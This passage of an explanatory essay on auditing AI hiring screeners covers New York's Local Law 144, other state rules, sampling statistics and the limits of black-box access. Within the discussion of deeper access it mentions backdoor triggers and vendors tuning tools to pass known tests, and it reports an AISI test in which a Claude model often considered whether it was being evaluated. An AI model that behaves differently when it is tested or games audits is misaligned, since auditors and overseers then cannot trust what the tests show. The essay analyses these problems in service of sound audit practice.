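Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

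Better enforcement would help most if the city also changed who decides what the law covers. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the agency before using a tool. Together, these changes would make a missing audit much stronger evidence of a violation, because an employer could no longer avoid the law by changing the weight it gives a score.

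### Other laws on testing

Few other jurisdictions have copied the compulsory audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two states that chose different approaches. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Illinois requires notice but no audit, and as of June it had postponed work on the detailed notice rules. Connecticut's law, which takes effect on October 1, 2027, also relies on notice, and courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases.

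California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, likewise make such testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim. State regulators have been scrutinizing hiring tools more closely, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, required employers to assess high-risk systems every year for the risk of discrimination. The European Union's AI Act, adopted the same year, classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires providers to check their training and testing data for bias, but it does not set an impact ratio. Colorado has since moved its start date from February to June 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the hiring rules, originally due in August 2026. Employers therefore need to check the current text and dates of both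 laws.

Treating tests as evidence gives employers a reason to run them. New York's law gives them a reason only through fines, which the city has rarely, if ever, imposed. But using tests as evidence may also bring the problem of selective publication into court. An employer can test its tools privately and present only the good results. To obtain the bad ones, an applicant's lawyers have to know that the test exists and persuade a judge to order its disclosure.

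## Proposals for black-box audits and the case for deeper access

Even an auditor who chooses every test and publishes every result has to decide how much a good result proves. With only black-box access, the auditor can submit applications and read the answers but can't try every possible application, so any certificate is partly a claim about untested decisions.

### What 300 clean trials can prove

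Some failures are visible in a single decision. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a résumé screener overlooks a nursing license that is plainly on the résumé. The auditor checks 300 licensed nurses, drawn at random from real applications, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean result in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves

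(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could be as high as 1%. If the screener handles 200,000 such applications a year, it could be overlooking as many as 2,000 licenses. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

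The rule holds only if the trials are a random sample from real use. A clean result on résumés that the auditor wrote applies only to résumés like those. Even a random sample provides little information about small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the sample, only six of the 300 trials concern its members, and their failure rate could be as high as 39%.

The system must also stay the same throughout the trials. If the vendor updates the model after every 100 trials, the upper limit on each version's failure rate is about 3%. The auditor must also recognize failures, and a reviewer who notices only half of them can rule out only failure rates above 2%, rather than 1%.

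Auditors cannot use the rule of three to certify that a gap in selection rates is acceptably small, because no single rejection shows that a screener disadvantages a group. They still need a non-inferiority test for that. But the rule works for matched pairs. If changing the name alters none of 300 decisions, it probably alters no more than about 1% of decisions on similar résumés.

### Choosing queries to narrow the possibilities

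Random sampling doesn't use anything the auditor knows about the type of model. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies whether an auditor can measure a gap in selection rates with fewer queries by choosing each query based on the earlier answers.

Suppose the auditor knows that a screener passes everyone above some cutoff on a test scored from 1 to 1,000. A query about a score of 500 eliminates half the possible cutoffs, and ten queries are enough to find the actual one. The auditor can then apply the cutoff to the employer's list of applicants and calculate each group's selection rate exactly. With random sampling, measuring the gap between two groups' rates to within one percentage point would take about 19,000 applicants from each group if the rates are near 50%.

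In the general method, the auditor starts with a class of models the vendor might be using and discards any that contradict the system's answer to a query. The auditor can stop once the remaining models all imply nearly the same gap, even if they differ in other ways. Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor already has plenty of data about applicants and only needs to limit the number of queries.

The number of queries depends heavily on the class of models. To estimate the gap to within ε, random sampling needs roughly 1/ε² queries, whatever the model. For a linear model, which adds up weighted features and applies a cutoff, Yan and Zhang prove that the best method needs roughly

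min(d, 1/ε²)

queries, where d is the number of features. This ignores constants and logarithmic factors, and it assumes that the features follow normal distributions. If ε is five percentage points, 1/ε² is 400. Active auditing could then save a lot with 20 features but nothing with 10,000. For very flexible classes of models, Yan and Zhang prove that no method can do much better than random sampling in the worst case.

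Active auditing therefore looks most useful for simple scoring formulas and much less useful for a language model that reads whole résumés. It also depends on the auditor being right about the class. If the screener with the test cutoff also rejects people with career breaks, the ten queries will produce a precise but wrong answer.

Yan and Zhang also consider a company that changes its model after the audit but keeps the audited answers. If an auditor has tested half of a group's applicants, a flexible enough replacement could change the decisions for the other half and move the group's selection rate by up to 50 percentage points. To prevent this, they propose a stricter standard under which every model in the class that matches the audited answers must have nearly the same gap. Meeting this standard can take far more queries, and for a very flexible class the auditor may have to test about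 half the group.

Yan and Zhang's published code handles only two groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) extends the approach to more groups. It also counts the individual predictions an audit exposes, since outsiders could use those predictions to copy the model. In the cutoff example, the auditor has copied the model completely. An efficient active audit can therefore reveal the trade secret that black-box access was meant to protect.

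### The case against relying on black-box access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors often need more than the ability to query a model. They distinguish white-box access, which lets an auditor examine and modify a model's internal workings, from "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They focus largely on advanced general-purpose models, so not all of their objections apply equally to a hiring screener.

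The first argument for deeper access is that a system accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can therefore miss rare failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior. This problem is most serious for a general-purpose model, because one dangerous answer can do great harm and some users will search for it. For a résumé screener, a random sample of real applications should reveal the common failures but could miss a rare one. If a phrase that triggers rejection appears in one résumé in 10,000, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it.

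Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately, and this objection applies fully to hiring. If a screener misreads a résumé in an unusual format, the resulting low score looks the same from outside as one given to a weak candidate. Plaintiffs in a disparate impact case normally have to isolate the practice that caused the disparity, so the outcome of a lawsuit could depend on whether the cause was the misreading of résumés or the way candidates were scored.

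Casper and colleagues warn that test results can mislead because they depend on the auditor's choice of queries. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to pass it. Developers clearly do this with hiring tools, which they tune to the four-fifths rule, but testing on fresh data would address much of the problem without access to the model's internals.

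The objection about explanations applies only partly to outcome audits. Many black-box methods explain a decision by changing the inputs and observing the output, but they can misidentify the cause. Language models' own explanations often do not match how they reached an answer. These problems are an obstacle for an applicant who wants to know why they were rejected, but a smaller one for an auditor measuring the average effect of a name, because a matched-pair test changes only the name.

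Casper and colleagues also point out that black-box tests do little to help developers fix the problems the tests reveal. Retraining a model on the failed cases may leave the underlying fault in place. For a hiring screener, this is mainly a problem for an employer that relies on an outside audit, because the vendor can already examine its own model.

Their most general claim is that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The rule of three is consistent with this, since it assumes random sampling and still allows some failures. An employer might accept a system that overlooks 1% of licenses, but nobody should accept a model with hundreds of millions of users that gives dangerous answers 1% of the time.

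White-box methods might provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If nobody could tell a user's politics from the model's internal state, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of sample conversations. They acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and hard to apply to large models.

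The same check would be less useful for a résumé screener. Gaebler and colleagues found that applications can reveal gender even without names, so an auditor would probably find traces of gender inside almost any capable screener. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the screener had used those traces to reject anyone.

### Why auditors still need outcomes

Auditors who can inspect a model still need to count its decisions. An auditor might read in a scoring formula that a career break lowers an applicant's score by 20 points and still not know how many women lose an interview as a result. That number depends on who applies, where the cutoff is and what recruiters do with the scores.

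Outcome evidence also lets an employer compare software with people. An auditor can't inspect how a recruiter's mind works, but can calculate selection rates for both the recruiters and the tool that replaced them. Without that comparison, an employer might abandon a flawed tool for a worse manual process.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit. It is the least intrusive form of access to a trained model, it works for any type of model, and it produces evidence about the specific system being audited. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access, so it is largely compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument.

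Companies have sometimes gone further and treated black-box access as enough. While lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is partly right, because a trained model's source code reveals little about whom the model rejects. But an auditor could also ask for training data or internal test results, which could be much more informative.

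*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also says that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. This is too strong, because a system may act differently when someone is testing it. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure is reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It does not show that a résumé screener built on such a model would treat test applications differently from real ones, but an auditor can no longer assume that the screener would treat them the same.

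### Showing that a less discriminatory model exists

Queries are especially inadequate for the last step of a disparate impact case, where the plaintiff must show that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative. The obvious way to prove this is to build one, but few plaintiffs can afford to train a model comparable to the vendor's, and the vendor is likely to claim that its model and training data are trade secrets.

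Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose estimating whether a better model exists without building it. They plot models on a graph with the gap between groups on one axis and prediction error on the other. The Pareto frontier is the curve of the best possible models, whose error can't be reduced without widening the gap. If the vendor's model lies well away from this curve, a less discriminatory model with the same error should exist. Suppose the vendor's model has a gap of 12 points, and a model on the frontier has the same error but a gap of five points. Then at least seven points of the vendor's gap were avoidable.

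Tracing the frontier normally requires training many models as large as the vendor's, which costs even more than building one alternative. Cen and colleagues instead derive a scaling law, a formula that predicts a large model's results from those of small ones. In simplified form, it is

loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + f(gap)

Here N is the size of the model, D is the number of training records, and f is a curve with three more constants. A larger model or more data lowers the whole frontier without changing its shape. If C₃ is 0.5, for example, a model 100 times larger has a size term one-tenth as big. The plaintiff trains small models to estimate the seven constants, then enters the size of the vendor's model and its number of training records into the formula.

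In principle, seven small models are enough, although more would give better estimates. The plaintiff also needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and the two figures for the vendor's model. This requires more than black-box access, but much less access than vendors have refused to provide in past cases.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each. They trained three models at each of 100 levels of penalty on the gap. One set of constants fit the frontiers for several model sizes well but not perfectly, even though the artificial data violated one of the theory's assumptions. The experiments varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. A more convincing test would use small models to predict the frontier for a much larger one trained on real hiring data.

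Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative, because the small models a plaintiff finds are rarely the best possible and the formula gives an upper limit on the frontier's error. That is a good reason to trust a large estimated distance, but several sets of constants can fit the same results. They suggest that a plaintiff might choose a curve lying entirely below the observed points, which would make the vendor's model look worse. The vendor's experts would surely object, so a plaintiff should report the result for every curve that fits reasonably well.

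The measures may not match the legal question either. The formula uses the gap between the groups' average predictions, but an employer that selects applicants above a cutoff could have a large gap in selection rates even when the average gap is small. The formula also treats models with the same prediction error as equally useful. If the training data contain biased supervisor ratings, a model whose predictions differ from those ratings may be better for choosing workers.

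Cen and colleagues do not know whether courts would accept this evidence as proof, but they suggest it could at least support a request for the model or the training data. That seems the most realistic use of it for now. The evidence would become more valuable if courts adopted the Justice Department's 2026 view that plaintiffs must identify an alternative in every case.

### Safeguards for the sample

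For most hiring audits, the best protection against misleading tests is to sample ordinary decisions from the employer's records. The system processed those applications before anyone selected them for an audit, so they carried no special signs of being a test. For a matched-pair test, the auditor still has to submit altered versions of some applications, preferably mixed in with normal ones.

The auditor should draw the sample, because a vendor that chooses the records can leave out the bad ones. Suppose a screener fails in 3% of cases. A random sample of 300 would contain no failures only about once in 9,000 draws, but a vendor that knows which cases failed could supply 300 records without a failure every time. The auditor also needs to check that the list of applications is complete, for instance by comparing it with the confirmation emails sent to applicants.

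These audits require logs. For each decision, the employer or vendor should keep the application as the system received it, the score, the cutoff, the job, the model version and, for a language model, the prompt. Applicants' race and sex are sensitive, so the employer could store them separately and link them to decisions only for an audit.

The vendor should also keep a working copy of each version, so that an auditor can repeat an old decision and measure how much an update changed the tool's decisions. If the old and new versions agree on all of 3,000 randomly chosen applications, then by the rule of three they probably disagree on at most 0.1% of similar ones. The auditor would still need a separate check for any small group. A vendor that relies on another company's language model may be unable to keep old versions. If so, the employer should treat each update as a new tool.

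Cryptography can protect some of these records without exposing them. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a scheme in which a provider commits to one secret model, and a verifier holds a coded fingerprint of each real query and its answer. The provider later proves that the gap in selection rates across those records is below a set limit. It cannot replace the model or change the answers without being detected. But the proof does not establish that applicants' race or sex was recorded correctly, or rule out a larger gap for a particular job.

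### Secure access to internals

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can examine a model's internals without taking a copy. A developer could keep the model on its own servers and let auditors analyze it remotely. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model, then have the developer run them on the real one. How to make remote access both flexible and secure is an open research problem, because some internal data would let an outsider reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for developers to contest particular requests.

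Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's 300-plus inspectors visit nuclear sites. Working on site gives auditors more freedom but costs more. Financial auditing offers a legal model, with confidentiality agreements, common standards and rules against conflicts of interest. Developers have little incentive to offer such access voluntarily, since it could expose faults and create legal liability, so getting it will probably require a law or a court order.

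For a hiring screener, an auditor should usually ask for documents and data before asking for the model's weights. A list of inputs could reveal that the tool uses zip codes, and the training labels could show that it learned from biased ratings. Records of rejected versions might show that the vendor had already built a less discriminatory alternative. An auditor could not learn these things from selection rates, and most of these materials are easier to interpret than the inside of a neural network.
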